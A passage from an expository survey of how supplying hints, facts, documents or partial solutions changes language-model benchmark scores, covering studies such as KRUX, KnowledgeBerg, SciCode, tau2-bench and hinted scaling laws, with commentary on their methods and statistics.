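Llama's unaided score on GPQA is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, Llama could answer about 4% of the questions without hints and 25% with them, while Qwen went from 14% to 30%. Dividing each corrected gain by the corrected hinted score suggests that Llama lacked the facts for about four fifths of the questions it could answer with hints, and Qwen for about half. These estimates assume that the hints supplied only facts, and the true shares are lower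 if the hints also supplied some of the reasoning.

Li and colleagues also trained three versions of each model on worked reasoning from an earlier release of DeepSeek-R1. The "Math" version was trained on about 462,000 mathematics examples, the "STEM" version on about 512,000 science and engineering examples, and the "BOTH" version on both sets. None of them matched the original models when those were given DeepSeek-R1's ingredients. On GPQA, the best further-trained Qwen scored 41.63% and the best further-trained Llama 39.43%.

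Li and colleagues describe this as an advantage of at least 10% for supplied knowledge over reasoning training. The percentage is a relative difference in accuracy, which for Llama on GPQA amounts to 4.1 percentage points. They conclude that getting the right facts is a key bottleneck. The comparison favors the hinted model, though, because a much stronger model has just worked through the same question for it. Li and colleagues themselves call the result an upper bound.

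The further-trained versions gained from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients as well. The table below compares each model's accuracy with its own ingredients and with DeepSeek-R1's. The relative error reductions are calculations from the published accuracies, with the own-ingredient run as the baseline:

| Model | GPQA accuracy | Gain in points | Relative error reduction | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Gain in points | Relative error reduction |
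|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% → 47.2% | 13.0 | 20% | 59.0% → 68.9% | 9.8 | 24% |
| Qwen-STEM | 41.6% → 52.5% | 10.9 | 19% | 64.7% → 69.7% | 5.0 | 14% |
| Qwen-Math | 39.5% → 53.5% | 14.1 | 23% | 66.9% → 74.0% | 7.1 | 21% |
| Qwen-BOTH | 40.8% → 54.5% | 13.7 | 23% | 65.7% → 71.6% | 5.9 | 17% |
| Llama | 29.1% → 43.6% | 14.5 | 20% | 47.7% → 60.5% | 12.8 | 24% |
| Llama-STEM | 39.0% → 53.2% | 14.2 | 23% | 59.1% → 68.2% | 9.1 | 22% |
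| Llama-Math | 36.2% → 53.8% | 17.6 | 28% | 59.7% → 69.0% | 9.4 | 23% |
| Llama-BOTH | 39.4% → 54.7% | 15.3 | 25% | 63.8% → 72.7% | 8.9 | 25% |

It isn't clear from this table which exam depends more on missing knowledge, because the answer changes with the measure. Qwen gained more points on GPQA (12.95) than on MMLU-Pro (9.83), but the hints removed a smaller share of its errors on GPQA (about 20% against 24%). The odds of a right answer also rose more on GPQA, by a factor of 1.7 against 1.5.

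The difference between 20% and 24% is also too small to rely on. Li and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed. If a third of Qwen's GPQA answers changed between right and wrong in a single pair of runs, the 95% interval for the relative error reduction would run from about 12% to 28%.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-BOTH gained about four points less than Llama, but the hints removed about the same share of both models' errors. The smaller gain may therefore only reflect that Llama-BOTH had fewer errors left to fix, not that further training had reduced its need for supplied facts. Among the Qwen models, however, hints removed a smaller share of MMLU-Pro errors for all three further-trained versions than for the original. On GPQA, the share was mostly larger after further training.

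The shares may be larger because the further-trained versions had become better at using facts in general. Or the hints' style may have suited them, since they had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the hints. KRUX can't distinguish these explanations without hints from an unrelated source model.

### The controls

The most useful control gives a model ingredients extracted from its own reasoning. The prompt then has the same layout and similar sentences, but if the extraction worked, the ingredients add nothing the model didn't produce itself. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA went from 35.27% without ingredients to 34.24% with its own, and Llama's went from 28.13% to 29.06%. On LabBench, Qwen lost about 1.5 points and Llama gained about 0.9. So simply having a list of facts in the prompt does not help.

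(This is less clear for the further-trained versions. Li and colleagues print identical scores for them in the comparison without ingredients and in the one with their own ingredients, so one of the two sets may be mislabelled. Another of their tables gives 40.63% for Qwen-BOTH on GPQA, against 40.81% here, which suggests that the difference is small.)

Li and colleagues also treat the unchanged score as evidence against leaks, because they expect a list that gave away steps or answers to alter it. But a list can give away an answer without altering the score. If Qwen wrongly chooses option B and its ingredients point towards B, feeding them back will lead it to B again, and its score will stay the same. Ingredients that point towards DeepSeek-R1's answer would raise Qwen's score, because DeepSeek-R1 is right much more often.

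Using five random orders also shows how much the result depends on the order of the facts. With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, the standard deviation across orders on GPQA was between 0.9 and 2.1 points for the eight models, while the gains ranged from 11 to 18 points. Scores on LabBench were less stable, and Llama-Math's accuracy there with its own ingredients had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

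Li and colleagues then tested whether the ingredients helped by giving the model the steps to the answer. For each MMLU-Pro question, they mixed its ingredients with those of five other questions in the same subject and shuffled the list. They reasoned that if the gains came from solution steps for one specific question, the extra material should greatly reduce or eliminate the gains. The average gain across the eight models fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4 and Llama-Math's from 9.4 to 3.6.

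That shows models can often find the useful facts among related ones. It is weaker evidence about leaks, because the matched ingredients were still in the prompt, and a sentence that rules out two options can still do so among forty others. Replacing the matched ingredients entirely would be a better test, and other researchers have run placebo tests of that kind.

The size of the gain depended on which model extracted the ingredients. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash extracting ingredients from the same reasoning, and the direction of the result held each time. But Qwen's gain on GPQA was 13.0 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the extractor, 11.7 with Gemini 3 Flash and 8.5 with Qwen3-30B. On MMLU-Pro, switching the extractor from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3-30B cut the gain from 9.8 points to 4.6. With Qwen3-30B's lists, the relative error reduction works out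 to about 13% on GPQA and 12% on MMLU-Pro, so which exam shows the larger reduction also depends on the extractor.

### Whether the models already knew the facts

Li and colleagues concede that DeepSeek-R1's ingredients may have supplied facts the models never learned, facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve, or both. Either way, receiving the key facts may narrow a model's search and make the problem easier.

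Li and colleagues used the quiz described earlier to investigate this. A model turned ingredients into multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and four to six wrong ones. For example, an ingredient about the cause of a pattern in a certain kind of spectroscopy became a question about what causes that pattern. As with the MMLU-Pro facts, training on mathematics made little difference to scores on the GPQA facts. Qwen scored 72.3% and Qwen-Math 73.0%, while Llama scored 70.9% and Llama-Math 68.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the training had mainly improved recall.

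That is a reasonable explanation for the advantage of the Math versions. It doesn't settle what the much larger gains from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients mean, because the quiz covered only facts from the Math versions' reasoning. Qwen might have learned most of the facts that appear in Qwen-Math's reasoning and still lack many of those in DeepSeek-R1's. A quiz on DeepSeek-R1's ingredients would have tested whether it lacks them.

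Qwen-Math got 27% of the GPQA quiz questions wrong, even though they were about statements from its own reasoning. Some of those statements may have been false, some quiz questions may have been faulty, and a model may write a fact in context that it can't pick out of a list later. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The model may also answer correctly by recognising a fact it couldn't have recalled unaided.

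KRUX's models are small and date from 2024, and GPQA has since become easy for the strongest models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is a leaderboard for a 198-question subset on which experts agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led it on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, or about nine errors. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests. Repeating KRUX on a current leading model would therefore need harder questions.

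### When knowledge helps only with reasoning

In KRUX the ingredients helped on their own, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, found a case where supplied knowledge did very little until the prompt also encouraged reasoning. Each of their 4,800 multiple-choice questions depends on a complete list, such as the 88 official constellations. A model has to recall the list and then perform several operations on it, such as sorting the constellations into groups, counting each group and comparing the counts. The lists average 18 entries, and the questions have eight to ten options.

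Zhang and colleagues gave a range of open models the questions with and without the complete list, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The average accuracies were:

| | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the list** | 31.9% | 34.1% |
| **With the list** | 33.9% | 46.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, the list added 2.0 points, a relative error reduction of 3%. With the step-by-step prompt, the same list added 12.7 points, a relative error reduction of 19%. How much missing knowledge appears to matter for these questions therefore depends on which prompt is used. The pattern held across the 17 languages in the benchmark. On average, the list alone added 2.8 points and the step-by-step prompt alone added 3.1. Adding the step-by-step prompt to the list gave a further 13.6 points, with a range from 10.2 to 16.9.

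Asking the models to write out the relevant items themselves was much less effective. It raised average accuracy to 33.3%, or to 34.4% when combined with step-by-step reasoning. A separate test suggests that the models couldn't produce complete lists, which would explain the smaller gain. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the lists directly, no model scored above 37 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong entries.

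How much of a list the models could produce barely correlated with whether they answered the questions about it correctly. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 12 on the lists but answered 44% of the questions correctly, more than any other open model, while Mistral Small scored 33 on the lists and answered 20%. Better recall may help little if a model makes mistakes in the later steps, and models may be able to answer some questions by eliminating options without the full list.

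Zhang and colleagues also inspected 100 errors that Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger closed model, made with the step-by-step prompt. They attributed 42% to incomplete knowledge, 38% to faulty reasoning with the knowledge, 17% to not recognising what the question required, and the rest to flaws in the test. This breakdown matches the right-hand column of the table much better than the left, although it comes from a different model and relies on human judgement of each error.

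The difference from KRUX probably comes from how much work remains after the hint. A knowledge ingredient is a fact that was useful to DeepSeek-R1 on the same question, and often a mechanism that links the question to an answer. A list of constellations leaves the model to do all the sorting and counting. The small models in Yu and colleagues' study, which barely gained from facts about what objects were made of, may have had a similar problem. So a small uplift from one prompt should not be taken as evidence against a knowledge shortage until the tester has tried the same hint with reasoning allowed or encouraged.

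### Research code and customer service

Background knowledge also helps with longer tasks, but there it is harder to keep the two runs otherwise identical. For *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) had scientists write 80 research programming problems in fields from optics to ecology. They divided the problems into 338 subproblems, each requiring one function, and wrote optional background text for them. They tested ten models on 65 of the problems, comprising 288 subproblems.

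The background raised GPT-4o's score on the subproblems from 25.0% to 35.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 26.0% to 35.4%, relative error reductions of 14% and 13%. All ten models improved, although the open ones generally gained less. Llama-3-70B went from 14.6% to 20.8%, a reduction of 7%. Tian, Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker instruction following may explain the difference.

The effect looks quite different for whole problems, which count as solved only if every subproblem is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 12.3%, but the relative error reduction was only 8%. Much of the near-tripling comes from requiring several correct answers at once. For a problem with three independent subproblems, raising the success rate on each from 26.0% to 35.4% raises the chance of getting all three right from 1.8% to 4.4%, a factor of 2.5. The counts are also very small,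 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three of the 65 problems without the background and eight with it.

Tian, Gao and colleagues say that the improvement indicates a lack of "knowledge and reasoning capability" in these fields. Mentioning both is appropriate because they describe the background as supplying reasoning steps as well as knowledge. A passage that derives the equation for a physical system saves the model the derivation, so the uplift can't show how much of the difficulty came from missing facts. The prompts without background also included an instruction to recall useful knowledge, which may have raised the baseline a little and made the uplift look smaller than it would with otherwise identical prompts.

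According to the full title of *SciCode-Verified* (2026), defects in SciCode also led to underestimates of models' ability. Faulty tests lower the highest score a model can reach, so some of the errors that remained when models were given the background may have come from the benchmark rather than the models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed SciCode from its index of model capability in October 2026.

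*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares customer-service agents working from two different manuals, rather than with and without a manual. The agents are language models that can use software tools, and they were tested on 114 simulated telephone-support tasks. A second model plays a customer whose mobile data or picture messages don't work. The agent can look up the account, but it has to talk the customer through any changes on the phone itself. In the ordinary setting, the agent has a policy document with general procedures. The alternative version gives a more specific workflow for each type of problem.

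They describe the gain from the workflow version as slight. The official results, quoted in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), show a larger gain, from 34.2% to 51.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 42.1% to 59.4% for o4-mini, which are relative error reductions of 27% and 30%. Tian, Li and colleagues also calculate that, with the workflow, the two models completed 53% and 57% of the tasks they had failed in all four baseline attempts. The models would probably have completed some of these tasks without the workflow, because an agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row 41% of the time and may then succeed on a later attempt.

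Not knowing the procedure was only part of the difficulty. In settings where the agent controlled the phone itself instead of guiding a customer, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. These gains were at least as large as those from the workflow document, although the agent received no new instructions about repairs.

Barres and colleagues also gave the agent the exact sequence of actions that would solve each task, which helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. But when agents already had this sequence, replacing the ordinary policy with the workflow version made both models perform worse. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused the models. The uplift from the workflow document therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, even for one model on one set of tasks.

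### Tasks with unguessable rules

Tian, Li and colleagues assembled fifteen office and data-processing tasks that they intended to be impossible to do correctly without a particular document. The tasks included calculating the cost of a product from its parts and scoring the risk in contract clauses. Each came with a private document of a few kilobytes, containing rules, reference tables and sometimes useful code. The task instructions were byte-for-byte identical whether or not the agent had the document. They referred only to an established in-house specification, and the agent was to use common conventions if it couldn't find one. An agent without the document would therefore still hand in a definite answer.

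Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document (68.0%) and none of 75 without it. Its results with the document varied widely by task. It passed all five attempts on eight of the fifteen tasks and none on three.

The clean gap arises because Tian, Li and colleagues built tasks in which many rules are arbitrary choices among reasonable alternatives. In the product-cost task, the correct answer adds 12% for overheads at every level of assembly, treats a missing price as zero and marks a circular reference with −1. The instructions and data don't reveal these choices, so a model can't work them out by skill alone and is very unlikely to guess them all. Because the baseline is zero, the document also can't turn right answers into wrong ones, and the relative error reduction equals the gain in points. Tian, Li and colleagues note that other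 researchers report gains of 18 to 36 points from similar documents on tasks without deliberately hidden rules.

Not every task worked purely this way. Some documents contained code for calculations that are hard to write from scratch, such as a measure of how central each person is in a network. A capable agent could work these out given enough time, so a failure without the document shows only that the agent didn't do so within the test's limits.

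As a control, Tian, Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a false version of the product-cost document. It looked almost the same, but it set overheads at 15%, replaced missing prices with an average and marked circular references with zero. The agent passed none of its five attempts with this version, compared with all five with the correct document. This rules out the possibility that any official-looking document would have helped the agent organise the work and pass. However, the automatic checker accepts only results based on the correct figures, so an agent that faithfully followed the false document was bound to fail. The control covers only one task and one model, and Tian, Li and colleagues present it that way.

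Failure with the document is hard to interpret, because a model may fail even when it understands the rules. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, run with different agent software, passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the documents. It failed all five attempts at the product-cost task and all five at the contract task. Tian, Li and colleagues then put the rules and data for these two tasks into an ordinary conversation, with a shortened set of contracts, and asked the model to restate the rules before doing the task. It restated every rule correctly and produced the right result in all ten conversations for each task. Since it could understand and apply the rules, its earlier failures more likely came from finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

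#### Why this is narrower than expertise

An experienced accountant who had never worked for the company would also fail the product-cost task without the document. The accountant would know why businesses add overheads and could probably defend 12% or 15%, but could not know which figure this company chose. A score of zero without the document therefore doesn't mean that a model knows little about accounting. The size of the gap between scores with and without the document also doesn't show which tasks need the most specialist knowledge, since even a trivial calculation is impossible when it depends on a number the model hasn't been given.

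When an agent has the document, the test mainly measures whether the agent can find rules and apply them accurately over a long task. This is a useful skill that makes up much of office work. But experts also have to decide which facts are relevant, choose between methods when no one has written down a rule, and notice when a rule gives an absurd result. If the document settles these matters in advance, the test can measure little of that judgment. Tian, Li and colleagues acknowledge this, describing success as holding and applying "a supplied key", which overlaps with professional competence but isn't the same thing.

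### What a paired comparison can and cannot show

Paired tests can show that a piece of added text changed a model's results, since the model and the questions stay the same. They are much less suited to ranking tasks by how much knowledge they require. The following table puts results from all five studies on the same scale:

| Test | Model | Added text | Accuracy | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
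| Tasks with hidden rules | Claude Opus 4.8 | Private rules | 0% → 68.0% | 68% |
| τ²-bench telecom | o4-mini | Specific workflow in place of a general policy | 42.1% → 59.4% | 30% |
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 28.1% → 43.6% | 21% |
| KnowledgeBerg, step-by-step prompt | Average of open models | Complete list | 34.1% → 46.8% | 19% |
| SciCode subproblems | GPT-4o | Scientists' background | 25.0% → 35.4% | 14% |
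| KnowledgeBerg, ordinary prompt | Average of open models | Complete list | 31.9% → 33.9% | 3% |

The order of the rows depends at least as much on how far each hint took the model towards a solution as on how much specialist knowledge the task requires. It therefore does not show that telephone support requires more specialist knowledge than graduate-level science. The o4-mini agent received instructions for the type of problem it faced, Llama received general facts, and GPT-4o received background but still had to write a program. KnowledgeBerg appears both near the middle and near the bottom, with the same questions and the same list.

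Comparisons between models are safer when every model gets the same hints on the same questions, as with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients in KRUX. Such comparisons can show which models benefit more from those hints, subject to the choice of scale. They still can't show whether a model lacked the facts, failed to recall them, or needed someone else to pick out the relevant ones. For comparisons between datasets, a tester could at least have the same model write all the hints under the same instructions. KRUX did this for GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but changing the extractor, the model that wrote the hints, still reversed the datasets' order.

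## Hints given in graded amounts

Each comparison so far set one amount of help against none, and the result depended heavily on how far the hint took the model towards the answer. Testers can make use of that dependence by asking the same questions with several amounts of help and plotting accuracy against the amount. The resulting curve is most useful for models that score near zero unaided. Two invented models show why:

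| Share of the solution shown | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter | 0% | 20% |
| Half | 5% | 60% |
| All but the last line | 85% | 90% |

The models look equal without hints, and a before-and-after test that supplied nearly the whole solution would also make them look about equal. A test that supplied a quarter of it would suggest that hints don't help Model A at all. Only the full series of hint amounts shows that Model B needs much less help than Model A.

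In *Puzzling-Bench*, the amount of help also mattered for much stronger models. Removing the hints from puzzles that had two or more lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5, while removing the hint from puzzles that had only one changed accuracy by at most 4.8 points. But the two groups contained different puzzles, and people may well post a second hint because a puzzle is unusually hard. A proper graded test gives different amounts of help on the same questions.

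### Hints in three tiers

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Graders should cheat*, a paper mainly about automated grading. They gave the grading model a worked solution that the tested models couldn't see. They then used the same solutions to make hard problems easier for the tested models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each problem with its human-written solution and split the solution into three hints. For mathematics problems, it was instructed to write partial solutions, each containing everything in the one before, without giving away the final answer. One problem was to find every angle *x* from 0° up to 180° for which sin 6*x* + cos 4*x* = 0. The human solution rewrites the sum as a product, 2 sin(*x* + 45°) cos(5*x* − 45°), and then finds where each factor is zero. A first hint might show how to rewrite cos 4*x* as a sine, a second might add the product,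 and a third might list the possible values of 5*x* − 45°, leaving only simple arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues tested models on the GPQA science questions and on MATH-Adv, their selection of MATH problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 10% of the time. They sampled eight answers per problem. On MATH-Adv, the hints raised accuracy from almost 0% to 80%. The two Gemini models had nearly the same accuracy without hints, clearly different accuracy with one or two, and similar accuracy again with all three. The pattern held when other models wrote the hints and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided the solutions into a different number of steps.

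The hints also changed which model looked best. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gained more slowly as hints were added, and in the end even the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by more than 30 points. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o is relatively good at hard problems and the Gemini models at easier ones.

Problem selection could produce part of this pattern on MATH-Adv. The dataset consists of problems that the Gemini models failed, whether or not GPT-4o failed them too, which put the Gemini models at a disadvantage in the unhinted comparison. This can't explain why GPT-4o fell so far behind once the models had hints. Hints make a problem easier, but they also require the model to follow and continue someone else's partial solution, and GPT-4o may have been worse at that.

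A further test used 148 olympiad-level problems from a dataset called MathOdyssey, which Zhou and colleagues had not filtered by Gemini's failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's solutions with its own, with the reference solution in view. The table shows how often it preferred the other model's:

| Model | No hint | One hint | Two hints | Three hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 33.2% | 33.9% | 26.6% |
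| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 47.3% | 40.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.2% | 43.2% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-4o's scores again fell as the hints increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may favour its own solutions, but a constant bias would lower all four of GPT-4o's scores equally, not make them fall as hints were added. GPT-4 Turbo's results are less consistent, since its scores fell here but it had gained about as much from hints as the Gemini models on MATH-Adv and GPQA. With 148 problems, changes of about five points could be due to chance.

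### Three ways to vary a hint continuously

Three tiers are too few to fit a curve reliably. Suze van Adrichem, Luke Bailey, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford used a continuous scale in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. A *scaling law* is a formula that developers fit to the results of small, cheap models to predict how a larger one will perform. If the small models all score about zero on a benchmark, there is no trend to extend, but hints can raise their scores.

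Van Adrichem and colleagues write the hint level as *H*, with *H* = 0 for the original benchmark. They varied it in three ways:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. At *H* = 0.4, the model sees the first 40%.
- **Masking** shows the whole length of the solution but blanks out words at random. At *H* = 0.4, the model sees 40% of the words, scattered throughout.
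- **Logit mixing** adds no text to the tested model's prompt. A stronger "teacher" model influences each word as the tested model writes it.

Logit mixing works on *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The tester adds the two models' logits, weighting the teacher's by *H*:

mixed logit = model's logit + *H* × teacher's logit

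Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the tested model gives the right token a 10% chance and a wrong one 80%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 5%. At the standard sampling temperature, the odds of the right token against the wrong one are (10/80) × (90/5)^*H*. These odds are 1 to 8 at *H* = 0, about 1 to 2 at *H* = 0.5, and 9 to 4 at *H* = 1. *H* has no upper limit, and at very high values the teacher in effect determines the answer alone.

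For most of these tests, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full reference solution in its context. The prompt presented this solution as the teacher's own earlier answer and asked the teacher to solve the problem another way, which made it write a new solution instead of repeating the old one.

#### Removing the answers

Truncation and masking need solutions that don't state the answer. If the solutions did state it, *H* under masking would be little more than the probability that the answer is visible. The team used three benchmarks: the first 256 test problems of GSM8K, the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME (an American high-school mathematics competition), and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard exam covering many subjects.

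For AIME and HLE, strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced solutions until every problem had ten with the correct final answer. A Claude model then rewrote each solution to stop before the last step and never state the answer. The team searched the rewritten solutions for the answer strings and found them in 19 of 600 for AIME and 158 of 1,760 for HLE. Most matches were coincidences, such as the same number appearing as an intermediate value, and only four AIME solutions and two HLE solutions stated the answer. But a text search can't detect a solution that leaves only a trivial last step. The method also limits HLE to questions that a strong model can already answer.

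GSM8K comes with step-by-step solutions, so the team removed only the line that gives the final answer. For truncation, they also blanked out the answer wherever else it appeared, but they don't mention doing this for masking. The last worked step in GSM8K usually ends with the answer, so some of the gain measured there with masking may come from copying it.

### A joint law for model scale and hint level

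For nearly every model, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level. The rise was steady with masking, but truncation made little difference until it revealed most of the solution. Larger models generally remained more accurate than smaller ones from the same family.

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe all the results for a family and a hinting method with one formula:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

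Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *C* is the scale of the model, measured as the base-10 logarithm of either its number of parameters or the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. An increase of 1 in *C* therefore means ten times the scale. The other six quantities come from fitting the formula to the data:

- *A* is the level at which accuracy stops rising. It can be below 100%, for instance because the teacher itself makes mistakes.
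- *L* is the lower end of the S-curve.
- *F* is a floor. Accuracy stays flat at *F* until the S-curve rises above it, so the formula can describe a series of small models that all score about the same.
- β₁ is the effect of model scale.
- β₂ is the effect of the hint.
- β₃ shifts the whole curve and reflects how hard the benchmark is for that family.

If *A* is 1 and both *L* and *F* are 0, this is the logistic regression described earlier, so each increase in *H* multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, whatever the model's size.

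With six parameters per family, the formula missed the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Fitting a separate curve to every model and every hint level took 42 to 102 parameters and lowered the error only to 1.8 points for masking and 1.6 for truncation, while the error for logit mixing stayed at 1.7.

#### How much model scale a hint replaces

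The formula adds the effects of model scale and hints, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Accuracy stays the same as long as β₁*C* + β₂*H* does. One unit of hint therefore replaces β₂/β₁ units of *C*, which is a factor of 10^(β₂/β₁) in scale. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, a full unit of hint would raise accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in scale, and a tenth of a unit would raise it as much as about a doubling.

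The clearest test of this used Delphi, a set of open models trained by the same recipe with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, the Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored more than 7%. The smallest of those models, given the hint, therefore outscored a model that had over a hundred times its training compute but no hint. Copied answers may account for part of that advantage.

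The exchange rate between model scale and hints is steadier in some settings than in others. For Qwen3.5 models on HLE, it was close to the constant rate in the formula, but for the smallest Delphi models under masking, extra scale barely reduced the amount of hint they needed. The rate also applies only to one way of giving hints, because showing half the words at random helps differently from showing the first half of the solution. Measuring hints in bits of information is one attempt at a more general unit.

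Hints and training may supply different things even when the exchange rate between them is constant. The curve can show how much of a reference solution a model needs, which is a reasonable measure of how far it is from solving the problem. But because the solutions mix facts with reasoning, the curve can't show whether the model was missing facts, reasoning or both.

### Predicting larger models

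The team fits the formula to the smallest models in a family at every hint level, then sets *H* to zero to predict a larger model's accuracy. They compare this forecast with that of a standard scaling law, an S-curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints.

Across the model families and benchmarks, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the standard law. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, the standard law's forecast from the two smallest models was that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3.0 points.

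The largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOPs and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A hinted law based on logit mixing predicted this score to within 3 points when fitted only to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. The standard law's prediction was 13 points too low when fitted to the same models, and 12 points too low when fitted to models with up to 10²² FLOPs.

These results are impressive, with some qualifications. The main comparisons cover families in which some models score zero without hints and others don't, which is where a standard law works least well. The hinted forecasts won 17 of those 19 comparisons. Most of these forecasts averaged one from masking with one from truncation. On Delphi, masking tended to underpredict and truncation to overpredict, so averaging worked well because the errors partly cancelled. That may not happen with other models.

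The logit-mixing forecasts also needed repeated training runs. Small models trained by the same recipe differ by chance, so the team averaged three versions at almost every size. The average error was 3.3 points over nine forecasts of the largest Delphi model, each made from a different set of smaller models. With one version at each size, it was 10.2 points. All nine forecasts were of the same model, which was trained only once. Delphi was the only family tested that was designed for studying scale, so it is hard to tell how much of the error in the other families comes from the method and how much from differences in how developers trained the models.

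An alternative to hints is to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, which changes more smoothly with scale than accuracy does, and then convert that forecast into accuracy. For the first step, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the Delphi models, reports that a law fitted to smaller models predicted the largest one's final loss (its average error in predicting text) within 0.2%. But when van Adrichem and colleagues used only small models to convert text prediction into GSM8K accuracy, the forecasts were off by 16 to 24 points. The conversion failed, as the standard law did, because the small models all had accuracies near zero.

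#### Revealing the answer at random

As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that carries no useful gradation. With probability *H*, the test simply returns the correct answer on the model's behalf, and otherwise the model answers as usual. If its unhinted accuracy is *A*₀, its hinted accuracy is

*H* + (1 − *H*) × *A*₀

This rises smoothly with *H*, as accuracy does with the real hints, and the relative error reduction is exactly *H* for every model.

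Such a curve is useless for forecasting. Every model that scores zero unaided gets the same curve, so the hinted scores can't show which model is closer to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's hinted accuracy depends only on its unhinted accuracy and the hint level, anyone who knows that relationship can calculate the hinted scores from the unhinted ones. The hinted scores then add no information, so no forecasting method can gain from them.

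A smooth rise in accuracy doesn't show that a graded hint measures anything unless the hint also separates models with the same baseline, in an order that matches independent evidence of their ability. Truncation and masking did this often enough to improve the forecasts.

The team also treated repeated attempts as a kind of hint, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* tries was correct. Forecasts based on this generally beat the standard law's but were worse than those based on masking and truncation.

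### Ranking models that score near zero

Hints can also help rank weak models with little compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models whose accuracy without hints was between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and another seven between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. They established the true order by running each model without hints 4,096 times per AIME problem and 1,024 times per HLE question.

They then tried to recover that order from a single run per problem, using truncated solutions as hints. They spread ten hint levels evenly over the problems, from a tenth of the solution to all of it. They measured agreement with the true order by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Compared with a single unhinted run, the hinted run improved τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on HLE. Seven models form 21 pairs, so this is equivalent to correcting about three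 or four pairs on AIME and about three on HLE. Reaching the same τ without hints took about five runs per problem on AIME and six on HLE.

The best amount of help depended on the benchmark. The AIME ranking was most accurate with 70% of the solution visible and got much worse with all of it, while the HLE ranking kept improving up to the full solution. Masking was less reliable than truncation and did no better than an unhinted run on AIME, because some model families gained from it faster than others and overtook them. For larger budgets, the team used one hinted run and gave more weight to the unhinted runs as their number grew, so that any bias from the hints would shrink.

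The true order is questionable when scores are this close to zero. It ranks the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (2.6% on HLE) above the 32-billion-parameter one (2.4%), although the smaller model scored only 0.7% on AIME and the larger one scored 13.3%. The smaller model seems unlikely to be closer to answering expert-level questions, so HLE scores in this range may partly reflect guessing habits.

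The scoring method can also change the order. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared average accuracy with the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts. On AIME, the two measures gave the same order up to 50 attempts. On HLE, their agreement fell from a τ of 0.62 at 5 attempts to 0.05, or almost no relation, at 50.

### When weak models can't use strong hints

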